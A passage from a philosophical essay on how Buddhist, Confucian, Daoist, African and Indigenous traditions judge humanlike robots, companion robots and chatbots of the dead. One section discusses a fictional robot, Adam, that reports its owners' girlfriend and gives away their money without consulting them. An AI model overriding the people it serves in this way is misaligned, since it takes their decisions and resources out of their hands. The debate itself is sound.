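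Other Buddhists think machines could express compassion. Wise Attention, a Buddhist website, describes a proposal by scientists and Buddhist thinkers to stop asking whether AI is sentient and make care the overarching goal of every system. *True Love for the Artificial?* (Doctor, 2020) explores whether a bodhisattva, someone who vows to free all beings from suffering, could have a caring relationship with a machine. A bodhisattva already cares for people without believing that they have real selves, so a machine's lack of a self need not be an obstacle. Whether the machine can suffer still matters, because if it can't, there is nothing to free it from.

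Evans (2014) is wary of Buddhist enthusiasm for transhumanist technology. He argues that Zen teaches people to become fully present and human, and warns against confusing a moment of enlightenment with a permanent technological escape from the human condition.

### Robot monks and their critics

At a Japanese funeral-industry fair in 2017, a robot called Pepper wore silk robes and recited the Heart Sutra, a short scripture often heard at memorial services. Staff had to tie the ritual implements to its arms because it could not grip them. It cost about $400 to hire, nearly as much as a priest. Gould and Walters, two anthropologists, report that two years later nobody had booked it for a funeral.

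Gould and Walters use Pepper to criticise "techno-salvationism", the belief that the right technology can correct human moral failings. A robot's lack of greed, hunger and lust doesn't make it a perfect monk, because a monk renounces things he wants. Walters's point that perfect performance of Hindu ritual might need no people also applies here. Gould and Walters add that the people who build the robots have failings of their own.

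Their criticism applies best to practices meant to change the practitioner, such as meditation, because a person does not become calmer when a machine meditates for him. The criticism is weaker for a funeral recitation, which families commission for the benefit of the dead and often do not understand.

Since 2019, Kodaiji, a Zen temple in Kyoto, has had Mindar, an android that delivers sermons in the form of Kannon, the bodhisattva of compassion. Kodaiji presents Mindar as a Buddhist image that can speak, and reports that visitors found its sermon easy to understand. Buddhistdoor Global notes that Kannon takes on countless forms in the Lotus Sutra, which makes an android easier to accept. But a developer has to write Kannon's words, so a worshipper could raise the same complaint Hindus made about videos of Krishna.

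Falling membership has also given Japanese temples a practical motive to use AI. Ziegler (2026), in *Tempel in Japan kämpften mit KI-Mönchen gegen sinkende Mitgliederzahlen* ("Temples in Japan fought falling membership with AI monks"), reports that temples and researchers are using AI to make Buddhism more accessible. A recent example is Kyoto University's Buddharoid, a robot that delivers Buddhist teachings. In Bhutan, according to The Digital Orientalist's *Buddhism and AI* (2026), more than 200 monks and nuns of the central monastic body began using the chatbot BuddhaBot-Plus in 2025, and its backers hope to offer it to lay people by 2027.

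On 6 May 2026, South Korea's largest Buddhist order, the Jogye Order, held a ceremony for a humanoid robot in the courtyard of its main temple in Seoul. The robot, named Gabi, was 130 centimetres tall and wore robes. It took refuge in the Buddha, his teaching and the monastic community, and accepted five precepts adapted for robots. According to The Asia Business Daily (2026), these included not rebelling against humans, not deceiving and not overcharging its battery. The order's statement, quoted by Deseret News (2026), described the ceremony as a sign that people must use technology with compassion, wisdom and responsibility.

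IBTimes UK's *Humanoid Robot Gabi Becomes South Korea's First 'Honourary Monk'* reports that Gabi was remote-controlled and used prerecorded audio. If karma depends on intention, the robot made no vow, and any intention belonged to the people who planned the ceremony. The order describes the ceremony as a symbol, which fits this reading. The promise not to rebel is still odd, because it protects the robot's owners, while the usual precepts concern a person's own conduct towards all beings.

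Critics have worried more about how such events affect Buddhism. The Straits Times' *As South Korean Buddhism woos Gen Z, how hip is too hip?* (2026) places Gabi alongside DJs and fashion in a campaign to attract young people, and reports fears of commercialisation. The campaign has improved Buddhism's image, but the number of South Koreans who call themselves Buddhist has not changed. In NUS's *Why Robot Monks Cannot Replace Human Faith* (2026), the historian Jack Meng-Tat Chia argues that robot monks cannot replace human faith and points to less conspicuous uses of AI, such as translating scriptures and preserving fragile manuscripts.

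In Thailand, long before any of these robots appeared, Promta and Himma (2008) asked in *Artificial intelligence in Buddhist perspective* whether AI was desirable as well as possible. Thai monks follow an ordination rule that bears directly on machines that imitate people. In the story behind it, a serpent took human form and became a monk, but turned back into a snake when he fell asleep. The Buddha sent him away, told him to keep the regular religious observance days, and forbade monks to ordain anyone who was not human. Candidates must therefore still answer the question "Are you a human being?"

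Candidates for Buddhist monastic ordination are asked whether they are human, and a robot could not truthfully say yes. The Jogye Order avoided this problem with the robot Gabi, which Buddhistdoor Global reports took its vows as a lay follower and was only an "honorary" monk. The serpent who took human form to be ordained, in a story from the monastic code, had a better claim to ordination than Gabi because he wanted to escape being a serpent.

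## Confucian and Daoist objections: figurines, rites and the mechanical heart

Confucius cursed the inventor of humanlike tomb figures, according to the *Mencius*, a record of the conversations of a Confucian teacher of the fourth century BCE. In passage 1A.4, Mencius gets King Hui of Liang to admit that killing a man with bad government is no different from killing him with a sword. He then tells the king that there is fat meat in the royal kitchens while people die of hunger in the wastelands. He recalls that Confucius hoped the first maker of burial figurines would have no descendants because, as Eno (2016) translates it in *Mencius*, "these forms were made in the image of people and so used." Mencius asks what Confucius would then have said about a ruler who lets people starve.

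This was a severe curse, because the dead depended on their descendants for offerings. But Mencius was arguing about famine and did not explain what was wrong with the figurines. Readers have given two explanations.

### Two readings of the curse

On one reading, the figurines were dangerous because they could lead to human sacrifice. Eno notes that people usually see them as a humane replacement for burying real servants with their master, but that this passage treats them as an early sign of willingness to sacrifice life for a better death. The *Book of Rites*, a Confucian classic on ritual and conduct, supports this reading. In Legge's translation (*Text of Confucianism Part 01*), Confucius approves of straw figures but calls making wooden ones, which had simple moving parts according to *Peculiar Devices* (Sun, 2025), "not benevolent". The passage also raises the possibility that the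 wooden figures might lead to the use of living men. The *Book of Rites* expresses the same fear about pots, and recommends burying vessels that look complete but cannot be used.

This account is historically doubtful. Shang dynasty kings had large numbers of people killed for their tombs centuries before Confucius, so the figurines did not start the practice. He could still have feared its return. According to an early history, 177 people followed Duke Mu of Qin into his grave in 621 BCE, seventy years before Confucius was born.

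On the other reading, the figurines were disrespectful in themselves. Making a humanlike figure only to bury it as someone's servant treats the human form as disposable. This act-based objection fits the *Mencius* better, because Mencius mentions likeness and use but not sacrifice. It also explains why straw was acceptable, since a bundle of straw hardly looks like a person.

Neither reading condemns human likenesses in general, and Confucian families honoured portraits of their ancestors. Many Muslim jurists object to making the figure itself, but a Confucian who follows the second reading also has to ask how people will use it.

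### From tomb figures to sex robots

A modern Confucian argument against humanlike sex robots builds on the curse. It holds that whatever an owner does to a human-shaped robot represents doing the same to a person. Sex with a child-shaped robot represents sex with a child, and sex with a robot modelled on a particular woman represents using her as an object. The owner therefore shows disrespect for humanity even though the robot feels nothing. A second objection concerns consequences, since someone used to a partner with no wishes of its own may find it harder to practise *shu*, or reciprocity, which Confucius explained as not imposing on others what you do not want yourself.

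Many people already seem to accept the point about representation when the robot looks like a child. In 2016, Matthias Scheutz and Thomas Arnold asked people to rate whether various sex robots should be allowed, on a scale from 1 (completely inappropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The average was 5.92 for an adult-shaped robot and 1.89 for a child-shaped one, although neither could be hurt. Some respondents may have been thinking of the danger to real children, so the gap does not prove that they objected to the representation itself.

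The analogy with tomb figures is weaker for sex robots shaped like adults. Killing a servant to bury him with his master is always wrong, so a figurine that takes the servant's place represents a wrong. Sex between adults usually isn't wrong, so the argument must also claim that a robot that can never refuse represents a person whose refusal doesn't count. That claim is plausible when a manufacturer advertises the robot's obedience, but it doesn't follow from the human shape alone.

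Crash-test dummies raise another difficulty. Engineers give them human proportions and smash them into walls, yet hardly anyone thinks this insults humanity, presumably because it saves lives. So the purpose has to count as well as the likeness. If figurines did replace human victims, a defender of sex robots could argue that the robots might also spare some people from exploitation, though nobody yet knows whether they would.

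### Yan Shi's artificial dancer

A more cheerful Daoist story about a humanlike machine appears in *Liezi, Book 5*. Tradition attributes the text to the sage Lie Yukou, though it reached its final form around the fourth century CE. In Lionel Giles's 1912 translation, a craftsman named Yan Shi presents King Mu of Zhou with a figure that walks, sings when he touches its chin and dances when he touches its hand. The king takes it for a man. Near the end of the performance, it winks at the ladies of the court, and the furious king is about to have Yan Shi executed.

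Yan Shi saves himself by pulling the figure apart to show that it is only leather, wood, glue and paint. The king finds a full set of artificial organs inside and tries removing them. The figure cannot speak without its heart, see without its liver or walk without its kidneys. Delighted, the king asks whether human skill can equal the Creator's, and takes the craftsman and the machine home with him.

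Muslim jurists condemn the image-maker for setting himself up as God's rival, but King Mu offers the comparison with the Creator as praise. The difference is partly due to translation. In Sun's version, the king compares human skill with "the work of Nature itself", which doesn't imply rivalry with a personal God as strongly. The king is jealous while he thinks a man has flirted with his concubines, but stops once he sees the glue and realises the performer is artificial. A modern husband might still be jealous of a chatbot, because he might mind his wife's attachment to it even if it felt nothing for her.

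### The gardener and the well-sweep

The best-known Daoist objection to machines concerns a well-sweep, a wooden lever for raising water that looks nothing like a person. In the *Zhuangzi*, Confucius's disciple Zigong meets an old gardener who works hard to water his plot by hand, with little result. Zigong recommends a well-sweep, which is heavy at the back and light at the front and could water a hundred plots in a day. The gardener already knows about it and says he would be ashamed to use it.

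The gardener's teacher had told him that ingenious devices lead to ingenious dealings, and that these lead to what Legge translates as "a scheming mind" and others as a "machine heart" or "mechanical heart". Such a mind loses its simplicity, the spirit becomes unsettled, and the Dao, or Way, no longer dwells in it. The well-sweep would therefore harm the gardener even if it worked as intended.

Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to word an apology so that his sister will forgive him soonest. The message works, and he does the same with his friends. Before long he approaches every quarrel by working out which words will produce which response. The gardener would object even if every apology were polite and everyone forgave the man. He would object equally to a printed book of model letters that had the same effect, so his complaint is about calculation rather than human likeness.

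The gardener's position has a weakness, since the jar he uses to draw water is also a device. Elsewhere the *Zhuangzi* admires a cook whose knife has stayed sharp for nineteen years because he cuts only through the gaps between the ox's joints. This suggests that tools are acceptable when they require skill and attention, and harmful when they make both unnecessary. Some scholars think the well-sweep is only a metaphor for a calculating attitude, in which case a person could use one innocently.

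The story itself includes a criticism of the gardener. Zigong is ashamed, but when he reports the meeting, Confucius says that the man only pretends to practise an ancient art, and looks after what is inside him while neglecting what is outside. One can also doubt that people ever had the simplicity the gardener wants to protect. If they were already scheming before anyone invented the well-sweep, refusing to use it will not make them innocent.

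### Strange devices

The Confucian *Book of Rites*, as Sun quotes it, prescribes death for those who create "bizarre skills, and peculiar devices to confuse the masses". The Daoist *Daodejing* warns that strange artifacts multiply when people have many clever tricks. The historian Joseph Needham suggested that both traditions may have held back science in China.

Chinese courts nevertheless enjoyed humanlike machines. Sun describes water-powered acrobats that entertained a third-century emperor, and a Tang dynasty official whose wooden figures reportedly poured wine and sang at guests who did not finish their cups. In the Song dynasty, Su Song and Han Gonglian built a clock tower about 12 metres high, in which 162 figures announced the time with bells, gongs, drums and plaques. Some of these reports are probably exaggerated, but they make it hard to believe that officials executed everyone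 who built a moving figure. The line from the *Book of Rites* is about confusing the public, so it would apply more to a fake video of an official than to a robot dancing on stage.

### Companion robots and marriage

Confucian philosophers in China now disagree about companion robots, including sex robots. In 2024 Fang Xudong defended them. As he understood the tradition, a good wife is gentle, obedient and loyal, and engineers can program all three qualities into a robot. He also argued that because the robot is an object, its owner cannot be accused of objectifying a woman.

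Qiu and Cheng (2025), in *Would Confucianism Support Companion Robots?*, reply that Fang has misunderstood marriage. In early Confucian texts, husbands should respect their wives, and the groom shows this respect by fetching the bride in person. The doctrine that a husband rules his wife arose after the Han dynasty. They also object that Fang considers only what men want, although a Chinese survey found that young women were slightly more interested than men in non-sexual companion robots. Wang Pei and Chen Ming argue that Fang separates obedience from the family duties that gave it a purpose.

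Their reading of the early texts is better than Fang's, though it makes those texts sound more egalitarian than they were. The *Book of Changes*, which they also quote, puts the wife's proper place inside the home and the husband's outside it.

Qiu and Cheng make two main objections of their own. The first is that loving a robot violates *cheng*, or sincerity, which requires people not to deceive themselves. For the robot's affection to mean anything to him, the user has to think of it as someone who understands him, but he also has to remember that it is a thing, or he would owe it something in return. They add that calling such a machine a "companion" breaks the Confucian rule that names should fit what they describe.

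Their claim that this self-deception is inevitable is too strong. A woman can cry over a character in a novel without believing he exists, and she might enjoy a chatbot's conversation in the same way. The charge of self-deception fits better when she turns down invitations because she thinks the chatbot would be lonely without her. A company that programs the chatbot to say it would be lonely shares the blame.

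The second objection is that a robot cannot take part in *shengsheng*, the continuing generation of life. In Confucian thought, a marriage joins two families, honours their ancestors, and produces children whom the couple raise to be good. A robot can't have children, and Qiu and Cheng doubt that it could raise them, because children learn goodness partly from their teacher's character. They worry about this at a time when fewer Chinese couples are marrying. Marriage registrations fell by 20.5 per cent in 2024, though companion robots were still so rare that they can hardly have caused the fall.

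Taken alone, this objection would also count against a marriage between two seventy-year-olds, which a Confucian might warmly approve of. It also gives little reason to deny a machine to a widower who has already raised three children and wants one to talk to in the evenings. Qiu and Cheng better distinguish a robot from an elderly bride by arguing that spouses owe each other loyalty and help in hard times. A machine that its maker can copy, reset or sell to thousands of other people cannot owe anyone that kind of loyalty.

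### Caring for parents

Qiu and Cheng accept a robot that lifts an old man out of bed, but not one that chats to him like a loving son so that his real son can stop visiting. They express the difference through an old contrast between employing things and being employed by them. The son who would not leave his father's last night to a robot made almost the same distinction.

The reason is *xiao*, or filial piety, the devotion children owe their parents. Confucius complained in the *Analects* that people called a son filial merely for feeding his parents. People feed their dogs and horses too, he said, so without respect there is no difference. Qiu and Cheng quote a passage from the *Book of Rites* in which a son's deep love shows in his manner and his face. A robot can deliver the meal on time, but its face, however pleasant, does not show the son's feeling for his father. Qiu and Cheng also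 expect some sons to deceive themselves by treating the robot's constant presence as their own.

However, wealthy Confucian families had servants cook for and wash elderly parents, and nobody thought this made the children unfilial. A robot that does the same work should be no worse. Some parents might prefer a robot for bathing, since being washed by one's own daughter can be embarrassing.

Qiu and Cheng insist that children should spend the time a robot saves them on the family and not on their careers. This rule is harder on an only child who works a thousand kilometres from two ailing parents. She may have no time to spare, and losing her job would not help them. If the robot's conversation comforts them between her visits, it seems wrong to call her unfilial, though visiting less often because she knows the robot is there would count against her.

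### Chatbots of the dead

Confucians have unusually detailed views on grief, because mourning is among the most important of the *li*, the rites and proper conduct through which people become fully human. *From Personator Sacrifice to Digital Sacrifice* (2026) applies these views to "deadbots", programs that imitate a dead person's conversation. It accepts deadbots in funerals and sacrifices, where they can help the living express sorrow and respect, but warns against using them every day.

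The rites are supposed to let people express grief and to moderate it. Traditional mourning for a parent lasted into the third year and then stopped. A widow who talks to her husband's deadbot every day has no such stopping point and may come to depend on the program. This objection is about outcomes, so researchers could test it by following mourners who use deadbots. The article's other objection is that the act itself is wrong, because treating the program as a replacement for the husband is disrespectful to him and to his spirit, even if it makes the widow feel better.

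The article finds a precedent for the deadbot in the personator, a living person (a grandson, according to Qiu and Cheng) who took the dead ancestor's place at ancient sacrifices. Later generations replaced the personator with a wooden tablet, and then with a portrait. The article proposes the deadbot as the next step, both as an image of the dead person and as something a spirit could occupy during the rite. The widow could then speak to it on the anniversary of her husband's death and leave it switched off for the rest of the year.

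This is a sensible compromise for a family that already keeps such rites, but the history supports it less well than it seems to. The earlier changes, to silent tablets and portraits, meant that no one could speak for the dead, and a deadbot would reverse that. The grandson was also a family member with a duty to the ancestor, whereas a company's program has no such duty and may invent opinions the husband never held. Chinese regulators have drawn up rules for humanlike AI services, but limiting a deadbot to anniversaries would depend largely on the widow's self-restraint, and a company that charges by the month has an incentive to encourage daily use.

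### Rites instead of rights

Other philosophers think Confucianism can help people live with humanlike machines. Tae Wan Kim and Alan Strudler propose giving robots roles and obligations in shared rites, but no rights. They use "rite" to mean a series of connected acts, such as a greeting, through which people recognise the value of what they are doing together. Seok (2024), in *Digital Confucius and Virtuous AI*, presents their proposal as a practical approach to machine ethics.

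Kim and Strudler compare this arrangement to a basketball team. A player who fails to pass to an unmarked teammate lets the team down, but nobody would say she violated the teammate's right to the ball. Likewise, an engineer who recklessly damages a humanoid rescue robot during a test fails in his role on a team that includes the robot. One can blame him without supposing that the robot has rights. Kim and Strudler prefer this view because they think talk of rights turns people and robots into opponents.

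Kim and Strudler admit that present robots lack the mental and emotional capacities that rites require. They argue for treating robots respectfully anyway, because people make them in the human image and degrade themselves if they abuse that image. This is close to the second reading of Confucius's curse. On that reading, however, Confucius tells craftsmen not to make humanlike figures for degrading uses, while Kim and Strudler tell owners to treat the figures well.

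One objection is that rites require sincere feeling, which a robot does not have. Confucius called the "village goody man", who behaves well only for show, a thief of virtue. Kim and Strudler answer that this man's fault is hypocrisy, and that a robot need not pretend to have feelings. Their answer works for a rescue robot, but not for a companion robot that tells its owner it missed him.

Another difficulty is that rights are most useful to people whose teammates treat them badly. Kim and Strudler allow that a machine could have legitimate authority over warehouse workers if it served everyone involved, and say that workers should be able to object to its orders. But a worker who has injured her back may want a right to refuse a heavy load, whatever the team thinks of her. Kim and Strudler accept that their model suits close groups such as families, and that strangers still need rights.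 A warehouse with high staff turnover may be closer to a group of strangers.

### Robots with Confucian virtues, and the vessel objection

Liu (2023), in *Confucian Robotic Ethics*, goes further and turns Confucian virtues into seven rules for robots:

1. Fulfil the assigned role.
2. Avoid doing to people what they would most dislike, if there is another option.
3. Speak and act in a trustworthy way.
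4. Judge each situation flexibly.
5. Be humble.
6. Respect the task and the person addressed.
7. Help people to improve morally when they ask, provided this does not break the first two rules, and refuse to help them do evil.

She leaves out filial piety, arguing that it belongs to human families and that a robot with a special devotion to its designer could be dangerous.

Liu tests the rules on a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Her robot would pull the lever if it were the driver or a railway worker, because the job requires it to limit the harm. A passing robot would do nothing. Liu considers this restraint an advantage, since people have reason to fear powerful machines that sacrifice individuals for the greater good.

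Mencius said that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and compassion, and he did not limit this to parents or well-keepers. Yet none of Liu's seven rules clearly requires a passing robot to catch the child, even though catching her would harm nobody. Liu could add a duty of easy rescue, but the robot would then sometimes have to act outside its assigned role.

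Many Confucian scholars think a virtuous machine is impossible. In *Analects* 2.12, Confucius says that the *junzi*, or exemplary person, is not a vessel. A vessel has a particular use, such as holding wine, while an exemplary person can respond well to whatever happens and keeps improving. On this view, a program is a vessel because it carries out functions assigned by someone else. Seok reports that many scholars therefore see the phrase "Confucian AI" as a contradiction. Liu's robot is especially vulnerable to this objection because her first rule puts its assigned role before everything else.

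The vessel objection is that a machine does not cultivate itself, so it applies even to a chatbot that can discuss medicine, write poetry and plan a funeral. Seok replies that engineers could train a system through its dealings with particular people, so that it gradually learned the duties of an adviser or a friend instead of following a fixed list. Seok's proposal answers the complaint about fixed rules better than the complaint about cultivation, because a system can adjust to its users without caring whether it becomes good. Seok leaves open whether computation could produce the feeling and commitment of a human heart.

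Being a vessel is no disgrace, however. When Zigong, the disciple who recommended the well-sweep, asked for Confucius's opinion of him, Confucius called him a vessel. Zigong asked what kind, and Confucius said a jade one used in sacrifices.

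## African and Indigenous objections: personhood through relationships

Many Africans hold that people become fully human through relationships, much as Confucians hold that they do so through the rites. The best-known version of this view is *ubuntu*, a moral outlook from southern Africa whose central maxim is that a person is a person through other persons. Friedman (2022), in *Ethical concerns with replacing human relations with humanoid robots*, explains that biology alone does not make someone "fully human" in this sense. People must also develop a moral character, which they do by depending on others and letting others depend on them. By this standard, a rich man who never visits the sick or helps a neighbour falls short of being fully human.

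Philosophers across Africa have defended related ideas, but they disagree about how literally to take them, and this affects whether a machine could ever count as a person.

### Is personhood earned?

The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti took the idea literally. In a 1984 essay he wrote that in the African view "it is the community which defines the person as person". He thought that people acquire personhood gradually and that some fail to acquire it. As evidence he noted that English speakers call a baby "it", and that African communities hold elaborate mourning ceremonies for old people but not for infants.

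Gyekye (2002), in *Person and community in African thought*, rejects most of this. He finds it surprising that anyone would use English grammar to establish an African idea. In Akan, a language of his native Ghana, the same pronoun covers babies, elders and dogs. He explains the quiet burials of infants by other beliefs, such as the belief that too much grief would make the mother infertile. Akan speakers do say of a cruel or selfish man that he "is not a person", but Gyekye takes this as moral criticism, which makes sense only if the man could have behaved better. In his view, people gain or lose social status during life, not personhood. They are persons from the start because they have reason and a capacity for virtue, and he also cites an Akan maxim that all persons are children of God. The community forms them only in part, and they can reject its values.

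The Akan philosopher Kwasi Wiredu took a position between these two, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Akan Philosophy of the Person*. He held that every human being has an *okra*, a soul that brings basic dignity and unconditional rights. Personhood is a further status that comes in degrees, and people earn it by raising healthy children, helping relatives through illness and bereavement, and joining in village work such as building a bridge. An adult who does none of this can fall to the level of basic dignity but no lower.

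The view that people earn personhood doesn't necessarily allow robots to earn it too. Menkiti claimed that being born human is not enough to be a person, which leaves open whether being human is necessary. Wiredu holds that it is. A robot with a will of its own and a capacity for virtue would meet part of Gyekye's description of a person, but it would be hard to call it a child of God. Gyekye himself contrasts people with machines when he denies that a member of a community is a self "acting robotically" at the community's command.

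### Metz on what machines should aim at

Metz, who bases dignity on the capacity for relationships of sharing and care, has also asked what African values imply for the aims of machines. His chapter in Okyere-Manu's *African Values, Ethics, and Technology* (2021) is directed against utilitarianism, the theory that people should always do whatever produces the most well-being. He thinks it is the usual answer to how engineers should program automated systems, partly because pleasure and pain seem easy to turn into numbers. His argument has four steps:

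1. A machine that maximises utility does whatever it expects to produce the best balance of good over bad for human beings in the long run, counting everyone's interests equally.
2. Many African thinkers hold that individuals have a dignity that nobody may sacrifice for a larger total, that peoples have rights as groups, that family comes first, and that people may give up their own good for someone else's.
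3. In some situations, each of these values requires or permits something that the machine in step 1 would rule out.
4. So if these values are sound, designers should not build machines to maximise utility.

Most of Metz's argument is in step 3, which he supports with cases. To illustrate dignity, he imagines a self-driving car carrying two critically injured passengers, which can reach the hospital in time only by running down a pedestrian. A car programmed to produce the best overall outcome would kill one person to save two, but Metz says this would be wrong because the pedestrian has a right to life. A utilitarian could answer that people would stop trusting such cars, and more would die in the end. Metz considers a similar reply in the case of a sheriff who frames an innocent man to calm a mob, and answers it by supposing that nobody ever finds out. That is fair in a thought experiment,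 but a manufacturer with a million cars on the road can't count on secrecy. A utilitarian engineer might therefore program the car just as Metz would, but for a reason Metz considers mistaken.

In the case about group rights, which is harder for a utilitarian, foreign powers enslave a small African people and make it mine minerals for economies that benefit far more people. If those benefits outweighed the suffering, an automated weapon that maximised utility would help the enslavers, whereas Metz thinks it should support the enslaved people's revolt.

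His other two cases take place at home. In one, a household robot should by default save its owner's mother before a visitor, even if the mother is old and sick and the visitor is young and healthy. In the other, a parent should be free to set a care robot to rescue her sickly child before herself, even if her own survival would do more good.

The example of the mother is more convincing for sons than for machines. A son has special duties to his mother, but it isn't obvious that his robot has them too, and the visitor's children had no say in its settings. Metz's rule seems tolerable inside a house but wrong for a city ambulance. The example mainly supports letting owners decide what risks they take for others.

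Woodard, in *Metz on the Common Good and the Relational Theory*, suggests that some of Metz's own ideas could support a collective form of consequentialism, the family of theories that judge conduct by its results. If so, African values might count against a machine that calculates the best outcome in each case, but not against choosing its rules by their results. Metz acknowledges that he has set aside the version of utilitarianism that evaluates rules. Flikschuh (2025), in *How not to ground an African moral theory*, objects that Metz refuses to derive morality from metaphysics yet derives people's moral status from their properties. This objection matters less for Metz's argument about machines, which doesn't depend on what gives people dignity.

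Metz treats the machines as tools whose makers bear the blame. His conclusion applies as much to a driverless mining drill as to a robot nurse, so his argument is not an objection to human likeness.

### Mhlambi on the rational individual

In *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020), Sabelo Mhlambi, who writes on technology and ubuntu, objects that AI developers have relied on a traditional Western view in which rationality makes someone a person. He argues that personhood comes from relationships with other people, nature and ancestors. On this view, when automated decisions cause harm, they violate relational personhood.

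Suppose a lending program turns down a market trader because her own income is irregular. It has no record of the neighbours who would cover her repayments in a bad month, or of the nieces whose school fees she pays. Mhlambi's account explains why the refusal wrongs others as well as the applicant. If the bank responded by collecting data on the neighbours and nieces too, the program's predictions would improve, but the bank would intrude on more people's privacy without treating anyone more as a person. Mhlambi instead proposes changing how people build such systems. In an interview that the Berkman Klein Center (2020) quotes, he acknowledges that seeking fairness and consensus will make the work slow, and says "that's fine".

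Mhlambi draws too sharp a contrast between Western rationality and African relationships. Gyekye considers a rational will essential to a person, and some Western feminists and philosophers of disability ground personhood in relationships. In *Beyond a buzzword*, Nyamnjoh (2025) asks whether writers on AI who invoke ubuntu are changing how people think about AI's ethical problems. Still, if relationships make a person, as Mhlambi argues, a program does not come closer to being one by reasoning better than any human.

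### Could a robot belong to a community?

Nancy Jecker, Caesar Atuire and Martin Ajei think a robot could become a person under African conceptions of personhood. Their paper *The Moral Standing of Social Robots* (2022) compares two robots from novels. Klara, in Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun*, is a loyal companion to a sick girl, whose family grows fond of Klara. Adam, in Ian McEwan's *Machines Like Me*, is conscious and brilliant. He reports his owner's girlfriend, Miranda, for lying in court to convict a rapist, and gives charity the money the couple depend on. Miranda goes to prison, and a small boy the couple hoped to adopt suffers while he waits for her.

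Jecker and colleagues conclude that Klara is a person and Adam is not. They count something as a person if and only if it can commune with human beings and has social virtues such as kindness and loyalty. They don't require consciousness, and point out that in African relational thought people have duties to ancestors, whom Jecker and colleagues class as non-sentient. Although they consider Klara a person, they would save Josie first, other things being equal, because they judge from a human standpoint. They would still save Josie first if a later model could relate to her better than any human could.

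Klara is a poor test of whether consciousness matters. She narrates the novel, so readers follow her hopes and worries throughout and find it hard to think of her as a machine that feels nothing. A real robot with the same good manners would not provide this evidence of feelings. The comparison with ancestors is also doubtful, because people who honour ancestors generally think of them as relatives who once lived and still care about the family.

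The philosopher John-Stewart Gordon objected that Adam had done the right thing, and that a theory that denies he is a person must be badly wrong. In their reply, *Two Steps Forward*, Jecker, Atuire and Ajei (2022) say that Adam betrayed the people who had taken him in, without giving them a chance to discuss it. They add that Miranda lied partly to stop a man who had raped and murdered her friend from doing it again, although their first article says the friend killed herself.

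Jecker and colleagues reasonably object that Adam acted without discussion, but a human whistleblower may also ruin his family without asking them first. They do not think pleasing one's own circle is enough for personhood, since they deny it to a robot that helps its human friends commit terrible crimes. By that standard, Adam has a better claim to personhood than they allow, because he exposed perjury and gave to charity.

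Metz requires more of a being that takes part in a relationship as a full partner. It must be able to think of itself as part of a "we", sympathise with others and act for their sake. A chatbot that only produces the right words does not meet these conditions, though people could still direct friendly behaviour at it.

### Relationships that robots crowd out

Friedman also doubts that robots can be partners. She argues that people become fully human through equality, reciprocity and solidarity, and that nobody can have these with a robot. In her view, someone who sees much less of other people because he spends so much time with a humanoid loses relationships that would have made him a better person. She is concerned about individuals, such as a Texan in a 2019 documentary who tries to start a romance with a robot called Harmony, and does not predict that robots will replace human company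 everywhere.

This objection depends on robots crowding out human company, and some may do the opposite. The makers of Kaspar, a small robot, designed it to help autistic children open up to other people, though they worry that some children will find it more comfortable than people. Applying Friedman's argument to Kaspar would require observing what the children do after the sessions. In *Ubuntu, generative AI and machine-mediated relationships in South Africa*, Naidoo (2026) extends the question to chatbots that listen and console but do not share in human social life. A bedridden woman with no visitors loses no human company by talking to a chatbot, though her neighbours may then find it easier to stay away.

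Ugar (2023), in *Sex Robots and the Objectification of the Human Body*, comes closer to rejecting a humanlike machine outright. He thinks the problem begins with the robot's design, whereas other African critics had argued that sex is private and belongs between consenting human adults. In much sub-Saharan thought, the human body is sacred and has a dignity it cannot lose, so Ugar considers it wrong to make a complete imitation of it as an object for sexual fantasy. He also fears that users will start to treat human partners as objects. He admits that he has no empirical evidence for this, but his objection to the design doesn't depend on such evidence.

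Ugar's reasoning resembles the view that Confucius cursed the makers of tomb figures because they degraded the human form. Ugar's reasoning doesn't extend easily to other humanoids. Akan women who hoped for a child traditionally carried *akuaba*, small wooden human figures, and cared for them like babies. Respect for the body can evidently include making likenesses of it, so a critic of a robot receptionist would have to explain what is degrading about reception work.

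### Machines as kin

Younas writes that many Indigenous American and African cosmologies see powerful non-human agents as part of a web of mutual obligations, not as enemies. This generalization covers a very large number of peoples, so statements from particular peoples are better evidence. The best-known statement is "Making Kin with the Machines", a 2018 essay by Jason Edward Lewis, Noelani Arista, Archer Pechawis and Suzanne Kite. They write from Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota traditions, in which humans are not the centre of creation, and propose bringing AI into the circle of relations instead of treating it as a tool or a slave.

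In these traditions, kinship with nonhumans brings duties. Hawaiians trace their descent through a family in which the taro plant is the elder brother. Taro feeds people, and they must tend it in return. Pechawis asks what place AI could have in *wahkohtowin*, the Cree network of kinship that extends beyond humans. Kite applies the Lakota understanding that stones can have spirit to computers, which contain metals from the ground. She compares making a computer in a good way to building a sweat lodge, where the builders consider at every step what they owe to the materials.

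A machine can be welcomed as kin without proof that it is conscious and without a human face. If a computer is kin because of its stones and metals, a server has as good a claim as a talking android. The obligations of kinship could also be more demanding than many bans. A company that accepted them would have to take responsibility for its mines and make machines that people could repair. It is less clear what the machine could give in return, especially when its owner can change its behaviour overnight.

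### Ancestors, images and voices

Māori arguments often start from *whakapapa*, the genealogy that connects people to their ancestors, the land and the gods. In a formal introduction, a Māori speaker may name her mountain, her river and her ancestors. A chatbot that introduced itself this way would be claiming relatives it does not have. A *moko*, the traditional facial tattoo, can also express the wearer's descent, so a designer who invents one for a humanoid has either made up a lineage or taken somebody else's.

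One could answer that the machine has a whakapapa too, since its metals come from the earth, which Māori tradition personifies as the mother Papatūānuku. That might be a reason to treat the machine with care, but it would not make it a descendant of any particular tribe.

Among Māori, *tapu*, or sacred restriction, affects what people may do with images of the dead. Carved ancestors line the walls of many meeting houses, often alongside photographs of relatives who have died, so the objection must be to who uses likenesses and how, not to likenesses themselves. Food must be kept apart from tapu things, so a family that honours a great-grandfather's portrait in the meeting house might be appalled by an app that simulated him talking at the dinner table.

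The Yolŋu of northern Australia customarily avoid using the name and image of someone who has recently died. When the singer Gurrumul Yunupingu died in 2017, his family lifted this restriction by giving the public permission to keep using his name and image. A company that clones a dead singer's voice from recordings may have a licence from the record label but not the family's permission.

Control over the voices of living people matters too. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, asked its community to record phrases in Māori and used the recordings to build speech-recognition software. It refused to hand the data to large technology companies, and wrote a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. The broadcaster wanted Māori people to decide how their voices were used, but did not object to machines that understand Māori.

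### An objection, or a set of conditions?

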